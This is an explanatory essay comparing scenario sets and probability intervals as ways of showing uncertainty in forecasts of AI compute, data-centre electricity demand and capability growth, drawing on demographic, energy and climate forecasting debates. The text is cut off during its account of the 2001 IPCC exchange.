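# Scenarios or Probability Intervals: How Forecasts of AI Compute, Capability and Data Growth Should Show Uncertainty

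## What is being forecast, and the two ways to show doubt about it

Forecasts of AI growth estimate how fast quantities such as the computation used to train a model, the text available for training, the electricity used by data centres and the length of the tasks models can complete will increase. Forecasters show the uncertainty in these estimates in two main ways. Some describe a few possible futures without assigning them probabilities. Others give a probability distribution, usually as a middle value and a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. Demographers, energy agencies, central banks and climate scientists have argued over the same choice for decades.

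The choice between scenarios and probability intervals matters most to people who have to act early, such as a planner deciding how much power supply the United States should build for data centres by 2030. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a large data centre can arrive within 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines typically take three to seven years. The planner therefore has to commit money before knowing which data centres will be built. If the planner builds too much, someone has to pay for idle plants, and if the planner builds too little, the grid will be short of power. US utilities have already raised their five-year spending plans by 20 percent in about a year, according to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

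The planner may receive the three scenarios for 2030 in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an independent research organisation. In the low scenario, most of the data centres now under construction open, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning, and data centres use 9% of US electricity. In the medium scenario, everything under construction opens, plus 75% of the advanced projects and 10% of the early ones, and the share is 13%. The high scenario adds the remaining advanced projects and more of the early ones, which raises the share to 17%. Across the scenarios, data centres use roughly 380 to 790 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, compared with 177 to 192 TWh in 2024.

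The other answer might give a median of 600 TWh, with an 80% interval from 420 to 850 TWh. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published forecast.) The planner can learn from EPRI's futures what would have to happen on building sites for demand to reach 17%, but not how likely that is. The interval gives the planner about a one in ten chance of demand above 850 TWh, if the two tails are equal, without showing what would cause it.

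### The basic terms

A projection is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, whether or not its author expects them to hold, such as "if every data centre under construction opens on time, demand will reach 500 TWh". A forecast states what its author expects to happen, with or without a probability, for example "demand will reach about 600 TWh". In practice, projections tend to become forecasts. According to the National Research Council's *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000), demographers used to present their scenarios as hypothetical calculations, but the central scenario gradually became a forecast, and the scenarios on either side came to represent the reasonable range.

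A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future in words, numbers or both, such as "AI adoption stalls, chips stay scarce and electricity demand levels off". The simplest numerical scenarios, such as EPRI's low case, are called variants. A variant is a projection with its inputs set to high, medium or low values and no probability attached.

A prediction interval is a range that its author says will contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as the 80% interval above. It is taken from a full probability distribution, which forecasters often build by simulation. Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues did this in *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, starting from 4.3 gigawatts (GW) of existing data-centre capacity in four southeastern US states. Their program randomly drew one growth rate for 2024–2030 and another for 2030–2035 from a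 list of fifteen published estimates, calculated the resulting path, and did this 100,000 times. Each run is a sample path, meaning one future that a probabilistic model generates at random. The 80% interval for a given year is the range that holds the middle 80% of the runs in that year.

Four of the fifteen growth rates in that list are cases from a single agency, three more come from one consultancy, and several of the fifteen were originally scenarios without probabilities. If each entry has the same chance of selection, the agency's four cases carry more than a quarter of the weight because it published four. The arithmetic is sound, but the resulting odds depend on a judgement about which growth rates to include.

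Three more terms describe how well ranges perform. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the published ranges, so if twelve of twenty ranges contained what happened, coverage is 60%. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who called those twenty ranges 80% intervals was overconfident. Sharpness is the narrowness of a distribution, so an interval of 550 to 650 TWh is sharper than one of 200 to 1,500 TWh. Sharpness is a merit only if the forecasts are calibrated, since anyone can publish a narrow range that turns out to be wrong. For studies of the electricity grid, *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts calibration first and calls for intervals that keep their stated coverage even as the computing workload changes.

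We can measure the coverage of a set of variants once the outcomes are known, but we can't check their calibration, because the variants have no stated probability to compare the coverage with.

The range across a set of forecasts is also not a prediction interval, though a chart can make it look like one. EPRI collected nine recent projections of US data-centre electricity use in 2030, and *Estimating data center water use* (2026) gives their range as 235 TWh to more than 1,000 TWh. Xie and colleagues warn that such a spread reflects different organisations' assumptions and is not a statistical confidence interval. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attach the same warning to a chart of their 339 experts' median forecasts. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted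 for the other 49%, which a chart of medians leaves out.

### Three kinds of scenario

High, medium and low variants come from running one model with its inputs set higher or lower. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives a reference case of 649 TWh for 2030. Setting every uncertain input to its highest value raises this to 843 TWh, and setting every one to its lowest reduces it to 521 TWh. In the high case, for example, AI chips stay in service for 5.5 years instead of five, and idle AI servers draw 30% of their rated power instead of 20%. Smith and colleagues call the exercise a "stress test" and think it unlikely that all the inputs would reach their extremes together. The ends of the range are therefore less likely than the middle, but the report does not estimate by how much.

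In an exploratory set of contrasting futures, each future has its own causes. The International Energy Agency (IEA) takes this approach in *Energy demand from AI*, on the ground that the uncertainty about future demand requires it. Its Base Case has the world's data centres using about 945 TWh in 2030. Three other cases run to 2035. In Lift-Off, people adopt AI faster, supply chains hold up, and electricity demand passes 1,700 TWh. In High Efficiency, better hardware and software meet the same demand for services as in the Base Case with about 970 TWh. In Headwinds, slow adoption and local bottlenecks hold electricity demand at around 700 TWh. The last two are both below the Base Case in 2035, but the world uses much more AI in High Efficiency than in Headwinds, a difference that a row of high, medium and low figures would not show.

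The third kind is the single detailed narrative, which follows one future step by step and explains why each step happens. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example about AI. A narrative can show a chain of causes that a table of numbers leaves out, but each added detail makes the story less likely to happen exactly as described, even as it makes the story easier to picture.

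### The quantities that AI forecasters try to predict

Five quantities recur in the debate.

| Quantity | What it is | Kind | When an outcome arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model, in FLOP (floating-point operations) | Continuous | With each large new model |
| Stock of training text | The amount of human-written text available for training, in words or word fragments | Continuous | Slowly, and only as an estimate |
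| Data-centre electricity | Electricity use over a year, in TWh | Continuous | Every year, for each country or region |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% | Continuous | With each model that evaluators test |
| Arrival of a named capability | The date at which an AI system first does some specified thing | One-off event | Once |

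Even a continuous quantity needs a careful definition before anyone can check a forecast of it. The planner builds capacity, measured in gigawatts, but most of the projections above are of energy use, measured in terawatt-hours. The 649 TWh in the Berkeley reference case is an average draw of about 74 GW. Smith and colleagues estimate that serving it would take 148 GW of grid connections, assuming data centres use half of their connection capacity on average. Two people could both report "the 2030 figure" correctly and differ by a factor of two, if one gave the average draw and the other the connection capacity.

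The last column of the table matters for judging forecasts. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about both kinds of quantity. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, from a baseline of 1%, and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Electricity use can be measured every year, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* has already reported a 17% rise in demand from data centres worldwide for that year. The prize question will have only one answer, perhaps not until 2040. If AI does solve a problem, an expert who said 60% and one who said 90% will both have thought the outcome more likely than not, and that one result won't show which of them was better calibrated. A critic has to pool many different events to judge forecasts of one-off events.

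Continuous quantities partly share this problem. A forecast that is too low for 2027 will probably be too low for 2028 for the same reason. The National Research Council notes that errors in population forecasts are strongly related from one year to the next, so a long series of outcomes contains fewer independent tests than it appears to.

### Where the doubt comes from

Some of the uncertainty comes from random variation. A forecaster with the right model and the right inputs would still miss, because a substation opens in January instead of December or a company delays a training run. The National Research Council illustrates this with simulated birth rates for a typical industrial country. On one sample path, fertility falls below one birth per woman and then recovers to about 1.8; on another, it climbs to 2.6. Both are consistent with the same smooth middle projection. The council also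 reports that analysts disagree about how far research can reduce such errors. Some attribute the errors to limited understanding, which can improve, while others attribute them to randomness in human behaviour, which would keep errors from falling below a certain level.

A second source of uncertainty is unknown parameters, where the model is right but nobody knows the correct numbers to put into it. Two examples are how much power an AI server draws when idle and how hard it works when answering users' requests. When Smith and colleagues raised both values from 20% to 30% for servers that answer requests, their estimate for 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh. Their reference case also differs from the IEA's early 2025 projection, which used a broadly similar method and put US data centres at about 430 TWh in 2030. They attribute the gap to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers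 will ship.

The model itself may also be wrong. The Berkeley model multiplies the number of machines by the power each one draws, and every scenario in the report continues current trends. Smith and colleagues say they leave out technological breakthroughs, market shifts, new regulation and grid power shortages because quantifying them would be speculation. That choice is defensible, but it means that the range of 521 to 843 TWh covers doubt about the inputs but not about the trend. A probability distribution from the same model would have the same gap. Each run of the simulation by Manickaraj and colleagues keeps one growth rate for six years, so the runs reflect doubt about the rate but not variation around it.

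Deep uncertainty usually means that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Much of the debate over whether to use scenarios or probability intervals is about how much of AI forecasting involves deep uncertainty.

### Why small errors in the growth rate become large ones

Most of the quantities in the table have grown exponentially, with each year's value roughly a fixed multiple of the last. A quantity that starts at L and grows at an annual rate g reaches L × (1 + g)^n after n years. An error in g compounds each year, so for small errors, the proportional error in the final level is roughly n times the error in g, divided by (1 + g).

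In the Berkeley figures, growth from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030 is about 22.5% a year. If that rate were five percentage points lower, the 2030 figure would be about 505 TWh; if it were five points higher, it would be about 825 TWh. Modest uncertainty about the growth rate alone thus produces a range about as wide as the one Smith and colleagues obtained by setting six inputs to their extremes. The range also extends further above 649 TWh than below it (176 TWh against 144), which is why forecasters of fast-growing quantities often use a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

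The effect is more severe when growth is faster. Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to triple every year, but it quadruples. After five years, compute has grown 1,024-fold and the forecast was 243-fold, too low by a factor of more than four. The same error looks small when measured in time. A thousandfold increase takes five years at the true rate and about 6.3 years at the assumed one, so the forecast date is some 16 months too late. A forecast can therefore look good or bad depending on which measure is used. Converting between level and time also requires a known threshold. Forecasts of electricity use have one, such as the capacity of a grid. Nobody knows how much compute a named capability requires, and knowing the growth rate would not remove that uncertainty.

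### The three positions

Advocates of probability intervals want forecasters to state the odds, because a range without them can't be used to calculate risk or be checked for calibration. Advocates of scenarios answer that nobody has odds worth stating for quantities like these, and that a few well-reasoned futures prepare people better than a precise number with little evidence behind it. A third group wants to combine the formats. The United Nations now publishes both variants and probabilistic projections of population. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios of AI progress up to 2030 and asked their experts for probabilities, which averaged 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Conditional forecasts also combine the formats. They give a probability distribution for an outcome if a named event or policy occurs, such as electricity demand in 2030 if the United States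 limits new grid connections.

The three camps disagree about whether past ranges of each kind contained the actual outcomes, whether anyone can assign trustworthy probabilities to AI quantities, and which format helps people like the planner make better decisions.

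## The case for probability intervals

The fullest argument for attaching probabilities to forecasts comes from demography. In 1981, Nathan Keyfitz argued that nobody could blame demographers for failing to foresee the population twenty years ahead, but that they had a professional duty to warn users how large their errors were likely to be. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland note in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) that an article in the UN's own population bulletin called for projections with a probabilistic range of error in 1986.

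Without a probability, users have to guess what a high or low variant means. Lutz and Scherbov (1998), in *An Expert-Based Framework for Probabilistic National Population Projections*, point out that agencies sometimes warn against reading variants as confidence intervals, but most users do so anyway. Lutz and Scherbov see this as the only logical way to read lines labelled high, medium and low. An outsider will ask whether the range covers every possible future, 90% of them or some other share, and the agencies generally decline to answer.

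Probabilities matter whenever an error in one direction costs more than an error in the other. Suppose a planner is deciding how much power to build for data centres, and each terawatt-hour of shortage costs four times as much as each terawatt-hour of idle capacity. The planner minimises expected cost by building to the level that demand has a one in five chance of exceeding. At that level, the last unit is needed one time in five and idle four times in five, so adding it and leaving it out cost the same on average. With the illustrative interval of 420 to 850 TWh around a median of 600, the level is about 750 TWh. The planner can't calculate it from EPRI's three scenarios because they have no probabilities attached.

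Lutz and Scherbov work through such a case for Austrian pensions. They simulated the number of people over 60 for every 100 people aged 15 to 60, which stood at 31 when they wrote. To have an 80% chance of remaining viable in 2040, a pension system must be able to cope with a ratio of 71. For a 97.5% chance, it must be able to cope with 77. Politicians need these probabilities to debate which level of safety is worth paying for.

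Stated probabilities also help users decide how far ahead to look. Some demographers refuse to project beyond about 30 years because errors grow quickly. The National Research Council replies that if a forecast shows its uncertainty properly, users can judge when it stops being informative. Raftery and Ševčíková (2023), in *Probabilistic population forecasting*, add that people want probabilities to assess changes. For example, when a new census differs from the forecast, an interval helps users tell an ordinary miss from a sign that the forecast has gone wrong.

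### Why high and low variants are inconsistent

The National Research Council also argues that nobody could attach a consistent probability to a set of high and low variants, even if the agencies were willing to try.

An agency first chooses high, medium and low paths for fertility, mortality and migration, then has to combine them into a few complete projections. The US Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration combined the same components in different ways and got opposite results. The last column refers to the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 or over relative to the number of working age.

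| Series | Fertility | Mortality | Immigration | Range for total population | Range for the old-age dependency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, Highest | High | Low | High | Wide | Narrow |
| Census Bureau, Lowest | Low | High | Low | Wide | Narrow |
| Social Security, Low Cost | High | High | High | Narrow | Wide |
| Social Security, High Cost | Low | Low | Low | Narrow | Wide |

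The Census Bureau's Highest series combines more births, fewer deaths and more immigrants, all of which add people. The numbers of workers and older people rise together, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The Social Security actuaries instead combined many births with many deaths. The extra births add workers and the extra deaths remove older people, so the ratio changes a great deal, but the effects on total population partly offset each other.

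The Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050 show how large the distortion can be. The working-age population ranged 26% either side of the middle projection and the elderly population 27%, but the ratio of the two ranged only 3%. Bundling makes the ratio's range small because both groups exceed the middle projection by about the same proportion in the Highest series, and 1.27 divided by 1.26 is only 1.01.

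For these three ranges to have the same probability, errors in the two groups would have to be almost perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent, the ratio would be uncertain by roughly √(26² + 27²), or 37%. An uncertainty of only 3% requires a correlation of about 0.99. The council notes that the bureau did not state this assumption and apparently had not investigated it.

A correlation of 0.99 between the two groups is also hard to believe. Everyone who will be 65 or over in 2050 was born by 1985, so the uncertainty in 1992 about how many there would be came from death rates and migration. Most people who will be of working age in 2050 had not been born in 1992, so their number depended largely on uncertain birth rates. Migration affects both groups and would produce some correlation, but hardly one that high. The bureau also published other combinations, and the council concedes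 that a user could probably find a reasonable range for any one variable among them. But the ranges for different variables would often rest on different assumptions.

Scenarios have the same problem across years as across components. A high variant keeps fertility high in every future year, but real fertility fluctuates, so some of the deviations cancel out. The council cites work by the demographer Ronald Lee on the United States, where the range needed to contain the long-run average of fertility is about 60% as wide as the range needed to contain fertility in single years. A fertility range that suits forecasts of long-term population growth will therefore be wrong for forecasts of the share of children under five.

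Adding countries together creates the problem again, because the UN's high variant for the world assumes that every country follows its high path at once. In UN forecasts since 1970, errors in different regions were only weakly related, with a median correlation of 0.08 between one region's error and another's.

The National Research Council estimated 95% prediction intervals for population projections 50 years ahead and compared them with the range between the UN's high and low variants. For 13 large countries, the median interval was 73% as wide as the middle projection was large, while the UN's range was 31%. For regions, the median interval was 45% and the UN's range 32%. For the world, the interval was only 22%, because national errors partly cancel, but the UN's range was still 32%. By this estimate, the UN's variants greatly understated the uncertainty about individual countries and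 overstated it for the world.

### What happens when a forecaster stacks the limits

Starting with proper probabilities for each component doesn't solve the problem if the forecaster then combines the extremes. Suppose the error in a total is the sum of the errors in three components, which are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation σ. The 80% interval for each component extends 1.28σ either side of its middle value. Setting all three components to their upper limits puts the total 3 × 1.28σ, or 3.84σ, above its middle value.

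However, independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is √3 × σ, or 1.73σ, not 3σ. The stacked limits are therefore 3.84 / 1.73 = 2.22 standard deviations from the middle, and a range that wide contains the outcome about 97% of the time. Someone who took it for an 80% range would prepare for much more than necessary. To get a true 80% range for the total, the forecaster would have to stack limits of only 0.74σ, which give 54% intervals for the separate components.

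The gap grows with the number of inputs. If each of the six extremes that Smith and colleagues combined in the Berkeley report had been a limit of an 80% interval, and the inputs had been independent and equally important, the combined range would have contained 99.8% of outcomes.

The share of outcomes that a stacked range contains depends on the correlation between the components. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the stacked range for three components contains about 88% of outcomes, and it contains exactly 80% only if the correlation is perfect. A forecaster therefore needs to know the correlations, which vary from place to place. The National Research Council found that errors in birth rates and death rates in UN forecasts from 1970 to 1995 had a correlation of −0.63 in Europe and 0.75 in Northern America, so no single way of combining high and low paths would suit both regions.

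Simulation avoids the stacking. On every sample path, a program calculates the number of older people, the number of workers and the ratio between them from the same births, deaths and migration. It then ranks the results for each quantity separately. In Lutz and Scherbov's simulations for Austria in 2050, the 95% interval for total population extends about 17% below the median and 18% above it. For the dependency ratio, it extends about 19% below and 28% above. The dependency ratio, which had looked almost certain in the American variants, was therefore at least as uncertain in Austria, proportionally, as total population. These intervals are consistent with each other, but they still depend on judgement, because Lutz and Scherbov assumed that fertility, mortality and migration vary independently.

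### Three ways to build a distribution

A simulation needs probability distributions to draw from. Demographers have taken them from the past behaviour of birth and death rates, from experts, and from the errors in earlier forecasts.

A time-series model uses the past movements of a rate to estimate how it will vary in future. One widely used example is the mortality model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992, which Ševčíková, Li and colleagues set out in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015). If m is the death rate at age x in period t, then

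log m(x, t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + a random error.

Here a(x) is the average level at age x, k(t) is an index of mortality for the whole population, and b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to the index. The index changes by a constant amount each period, plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the model from historical data and then simulates thousands of paths for k. Since one index drives the death rates at every age, the simulated rates tend to fall together, as they have in the past.

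The National Research Council likes this approach because other researchers can test the model against the data and against rival models. But it requires long historical records, which few developing countries have, and it extends past patterns into the future, which some people find unacceptable. Analysts must also still use judgement to choose the model, and Lee used the Census Bureau's opinions as an input to his model of US fertility.

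Expert ranges need much less data. Lutz and Scherbov started from the values that Austria's statistical office had already chosen for its ordinary variants. For instance, fertility would reach 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 children per woman by 2010, and net immigration would be 10,000, 17,000 or 24,000 people a year. They and the office's demographers judged that the ranges for fertility and mortality would contain 90% of possible futures, and the range for migration only 67%. A program then projected the population 1,000 times, each time drawing one value for each component from a normal distribution and connecting it to the present with a straight line. A statistical office can adopt this method with its existing committees, and Lutz and Scherbov argue that nothing else will work for countries without usable data.

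The 90% figure is the weak point, because the office did not choose its range to contain 90% of futures, and the probability came afterwards. Lee also objected that straight lines leave out the ups and downs of real birth rates, so they can't give the right uncertainty for the age structure.

Lutz and Scherbov tested Lee's suspicion by rerunning the simulation with fluctuating paths instead of straight lines. For 2010, the standard deviation of the dependency ratio rose from 0.004 to 0.008, so the suspicion was justified for the early years. By 2030, the straight lines gave the larger standard deviation, 0.030 compared with 0.027, because fluctuations tend to cancel out over time while a straight line keeps moving away from the middle.

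The third source is the errors in old forecasts. A forecaster measures how far earlier projections missed and assumes that the new one will miss by similar amounts. The National Research Council did this for the UN's 1998 projections by running 10,000 simulations based on the errors in four UN forecasts made between 1973 and 1994. Its 95% interval for world population in 2050 ran from 7.9 to 10.9 billion, extending from 1 billion below the medium projection of 8.9 billion to 2 billion above it. The UN's own variants ran from 7.3 to 10.7 billion, so the low variant fell outside the interval.

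This method's advantage is that past errors reflect forecasters' bad judgement as well as their bad luck. Its disadvantage is the shortage of past errors. The council had at most four for each country at each forecast length, and none for forecasts more than 30 years ahead, yet it needed an interval for 50 years ahead. A researcher can create a longer record by calculating the errors that a simple rule, such as constant growth, would have made in the past. But these errors can differ greatly from those of real forecasts. Constant national growth rates would have produced about nine times as much error for the world as the agencies' actual projections did.

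The choice of method affects the resulting probabilities. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where Lutz worked, used expert ranges and obtained a 95% interval of 8.1 to 11.9 billion for world population in 2050. That is about 30% wider than the council's interval, and the council could not say precisely why.

### How the UN makes its probabilistic projections

The UN has to produce figures for every country, including those with sparse data. Until about 2010, a UN analyst picked one of three preset patterns of fertility decline for each country, which produced a single medium projection with variants around it. Raftery and colleagues replaced the preset patterns with a Bayesian hierarchical model. A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution for each unknown number and updates it with data. In a hierarchical one, the numbers for individual countries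 come from a shared worldwide distribution, so evidence from one country improves the estimates for others. Raftery and colleagues needed this shared evidence because the curve that describes a country's fertility decline has five parameters, and most countries have no more than 12 five-year periods of data for estimating them.

For countries where fertility is still falling, the model is

f(t+1) = f(t) − r(f(t)) + a random error,

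where f is the average number of children per woman, t counts five-year periods and r is the expected fall. The fall is slow at first, fastest about halfway through the transition to small families, and slow again towards the end. Burkina Faso, for example, had 6.1 children per woman in 2005–2010. Alkema, Gerland and colleagues, in *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections*, give an expected fall of around 0.4 children every five years until the rate has dropped to about 4, after which the decline slows. By the end of the century they project 2.1 children per woman, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 3.0.

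A different equation takes over once fertility has fallen below two children per woman and risen for two five-year periods in a row:

f(t+1) − μ = ρ × (f(t) − μ) + a random error.

Raftery and colleagues set the long-run level μ at 2.1, roughly the rate at which each generation replaces itself, and estimated ρ at 0.89. A country with 1.5 children per woman is 0.6 below the long-run level. Five years later, the expected gap is 0.89 × 0.6, or 0.53, which puts fertility at about 1.57 children per woman. The random error has a standard deviation of 0.10, so fertility could easily fall in that period instead of rising.

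A similar model simulates life expectancy. It projects women's life expectancy first and then the gap between women and men, which keeps the two from diverging. Raftery and colleagues cap the long-run gain in life expectancy at 1.15 years for every five calendar years, based on 170 years of records from the countries where it is highest.

The program draws 2,000 paths for fertility and 2,000 for life expectancy and converts them into birth and death rates for each age group. It then applies the cohort-component method to these rates. Women aged 20 to 24 who survive the next five years become the group aged 25 to 29, migration adds to or reduces that group, and births form a new youngest group. This step involves no randomness, so all the uncertainty comes from the rates that go into it.

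Each path gives a future population by age and sex, and the forecaster takes the median and percentiles across all the paths. For Burkina Faso, which had 15 million people in 2010, the median for 2100 is 75 million and the 80% interval is 41 to 126 million. For totals covering several countries, the UN's method also includes correlations between the countries' fertility rates. In a trial that used data up to 1990 to predict the next 20 years, Raftery and colleagues found the intervals reasonably well calibrated.

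Unlike the variants, the intervals are consistent with one another, because every quantity comes from the same paths. For Egypt, the 80% interval for total population in 2100 is 96 to 184 million, a factor of almost two. The number of people aged 20 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over falls from 10.7 to 1.4, with an 80% interval of 1.0 to 2.0. Someone planning Egyptian pensions can see that the population's size is very uncertain but its ageing is close to inevitable.

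The traditional variants are much simpler. In the high variant, women have on average half a child more than in the medium projection, in every country and every future period, and in the low variant, half a child fewer. The probability that the outcome falls within this range differs between countries. For Egypt, the fertility variants are close to the limits of the 80% interval, but for Burkina Faso, the 80% interval for population is much wider than the range between the variants. Alkema and colleagues conclude that the half-child range is too narrow where women have three or more children on average and too wide in countries with lower fertility.

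The UN issued its first official probabilistic population projections in July 2014. The latest revision, *World Population Prospects 2024*, covers 237 countries and areas up to 2100. Its medium scenario is the mean of several thousand simulated paths, and the UN publishes 80% and 95% bounds with it. Migration now has a probabilistic model too, whereas in 2014 the UN used a single central projection for it. The UN still uses scenarios alongside intervals to answer "what if" questions. The 2024 revision includes thirteen, and the three new ones show how sensitive the future population is to the adolescent birth rate.

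Probabilities also let the UN answer questions that variants leave open. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the 2024 revision gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, compared with 30% a decade earlier. The earlier figure could still have been useful, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who starts at 30% can be expected to reach 80% at some point in up to three cases out of eight (0.30 / 0.80). The current 80% could also change by a large amount.

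### Overconfidence, the past and structural breaks

Critics of intervals often object first to their reliance on expert judgement. The National Research Council favours probabilities but accepts that experts are often overconfident and may not be clear about which question they are answering. Lutz and Scherbov reply that their results don't depend much on the exact probability assigned to the experts' ranges. When they assumed that the official Austrian ranges covered 95% of futures, the middle 60% of their results for population in 2030 spanned 0.57 million people, compared with 0.58 million in their main simulation. The span grew to 0.73 million when they assumed 85%.

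That test is too mild to settle the matter. If a range that experts call a 90% interval contains the outcome only 60% of the time, the standard deviation should be almost twice as large as the one in the simulation. Lutz and Scherbov did not test anything below 85%. A better reply is that the same overconfident experts also produce the high and low variants. If they state a probability, someone can at least discover the overconfidence later and widen the next set of ranges. Forecasters who have enough data can also use past rates or past errors instead of expert judgment.

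The second common complaint is that these methods assume the future will resemble the past. The best-documented dispute is over the UN model's assumption that fertility would move towards 2.1 children per woman in the long run. Stuart Basten, David Coleman and Baochang Gu argued in 2012 that this assumed recovery was based mainly on European experience, and that there was no reason to expect it in South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore or Taiwan. Every simulated path moved towards the same level, so the intervals did not account for this error.

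Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they changed the model so that each country could have its own long-run fertility level. Among the 21 countries whose fertility had begun to recover, only Singapore's projection changed substantially. Its long-run level fell from 2.1 to 1.5, as the critics had said it should. The UN's later projections use country-specific levels.

This episode supports using explicit models, because the critics could point to one number and the modellers could test it. The test was limited, however, because Singapore was the only one of the five economies that had reached the recovery stage. The modellers had no direct data on where fertility in the other four would settle.

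The objection about structural breaks is harder to answer. The National Research Council says that demographers typically forecast under "business as usual" and ignore catastrophes. It lists past surprises including China's Great Leap Forward, antibiotics, the post-war baby boom and the rise in mortality in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Raftery and colleagues' original method left out 38 countries with generalised HIV epidemics because their mortality followed a different pattern. Ševčíková and colleagues explain that, for the 2014 projections, the UN adjusted the simulated life expectancies in the affected countries so that their median matched a separate projection that allowed for the epidemic. Forecasters can make this kind of correction once a break has begun, but they can't adjust for a break that nobody has thought of.

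Defenders of intervals have two replies to the objection that intervals leave out breaks such as wars and epidemics. Some catastrophes, such as nuclear war, would make the plans irrelevant anyway. Ordinary variants also leave out breaks, since adding half a child to every country's fertility doesn't represent a war or an epidemic. Both replies are reasonable, but a published interval still applies only if no break occurs, and precise figures can hide this. In the council's simulations, world population declined between 2030 and 2050 on only 9 of 10,000 paths. That number depends on errors behaving as they did in recent decades, and it doesn't include the chance that they won't.

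The problem is likely to be more serious for AI than for population. The UN's statisticians fitted their model to 159 countries, some of which had completed the fertility transition decades earlier, so their data included its later stages. Forecasters of training compute have only one short history of rapid growth, and no other case in which such growth has already ended. They would have to base the distribution on that history or on expert judgment, and neither provides much evidence about when the trend will break.

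## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Advocates of scenarios leave out probabilities because experts dispute which model of AI progress is right and because the outcome depends on choices that people have not made yet. Data-centre demand in 2030, for example, will depend partly on whether investors keep paying for larger models and whether governments restrict chip exports. Advocates think a single probability distribution would imply knowledge that nobody has, so they prefer to look for plans that would work in many different futures.

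*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's set of five futures for British policymakers, uses the same reasoning. The office says that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, does not go away when analysts collect more data or calculate probabilities.

Disagreement among forecasters supports this view. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, points to a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) debated the risk of human extinction from AI. They had incentives to persuade each other and months to do it, yet their estimates did not converge. A wide probability distribution could represent this disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, and the tournament produced no agreed way to do that.

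### Shell and the emissions scenarios

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s, its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described several futures for the oil market, including one in which producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply. When the oil crisis came in 1973, Shell's managers had already considered this possibility. Wack separated what was already settled from what was still open, and scenarios should differ only in what is open. If heavy rain has fallen in the upper Ganges, for example, floods will follow downstream days later, so every scenario should include them.

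Shell's success is one case, and people remember it because it went well. It shows that a scenario can prepare managers for a shock, but not how often scenarios do so. Shell still publishes scenarios, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew on Shell's 2025 energy scenarios when it designed its own for AI.

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic. The report contains 40 scenarios for the 21st century, grouped into four families with different stories about population, economic growth and technology. In one family, economies grow quickly and world population peaks around the middle of the century. Some scenarios in that family assume intensive use of fossil fuels and others assume a switch to different energy sources,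 so similar economic growth leads to very different emissions.

None of the IPCC's 40 scenarios includes new climate policies, because governments were going to use the scenarios to decide which policies to adopt. The IPCC did not assign probabilities to the scenarios or name a most likely one.

### The 2001 exchange over climate probabilities

In 2001, the IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that to combat warming, we must first assess how likely it is. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), Schneider argued that withholding probabilities would cause confusion, because users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. John Reilly and colleagues made the same argument.

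Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied two months later that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. According to the IPCC's summary of the fuller argument, published in 2001 and 2002, Grubler and others said there were good scientific reasons why nobody could determine objective probabilities for such events, and stressed the difficulty of assigning reliable odds to social and economic trends. A physicist can run a climate model many times, but the 21st century will happen only once. The lead authors had also agreed unanimously that no method of attaching probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted to pass the IPCC's review.

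Schneider had predicted that people would supply the missing probabilities, and researchers soon did. Reilly and colleagues published a 90% interval of 1.1 to 4.5°C for the same period. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, calculated a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C and concluded that both ends of the IPCC's range were very improbable.

A less expert user might have treated every value between 1.4 and 5.8°C as equally likely. That gives a 30% chance of warming above 4.5°C (1.3 / 4.4), while the interval from Reilly and colleagues gives about 5%, if its two tails are equal. A government that made that assumption would have planned for extreme warming as if it were about six times as likely as these experts thought.

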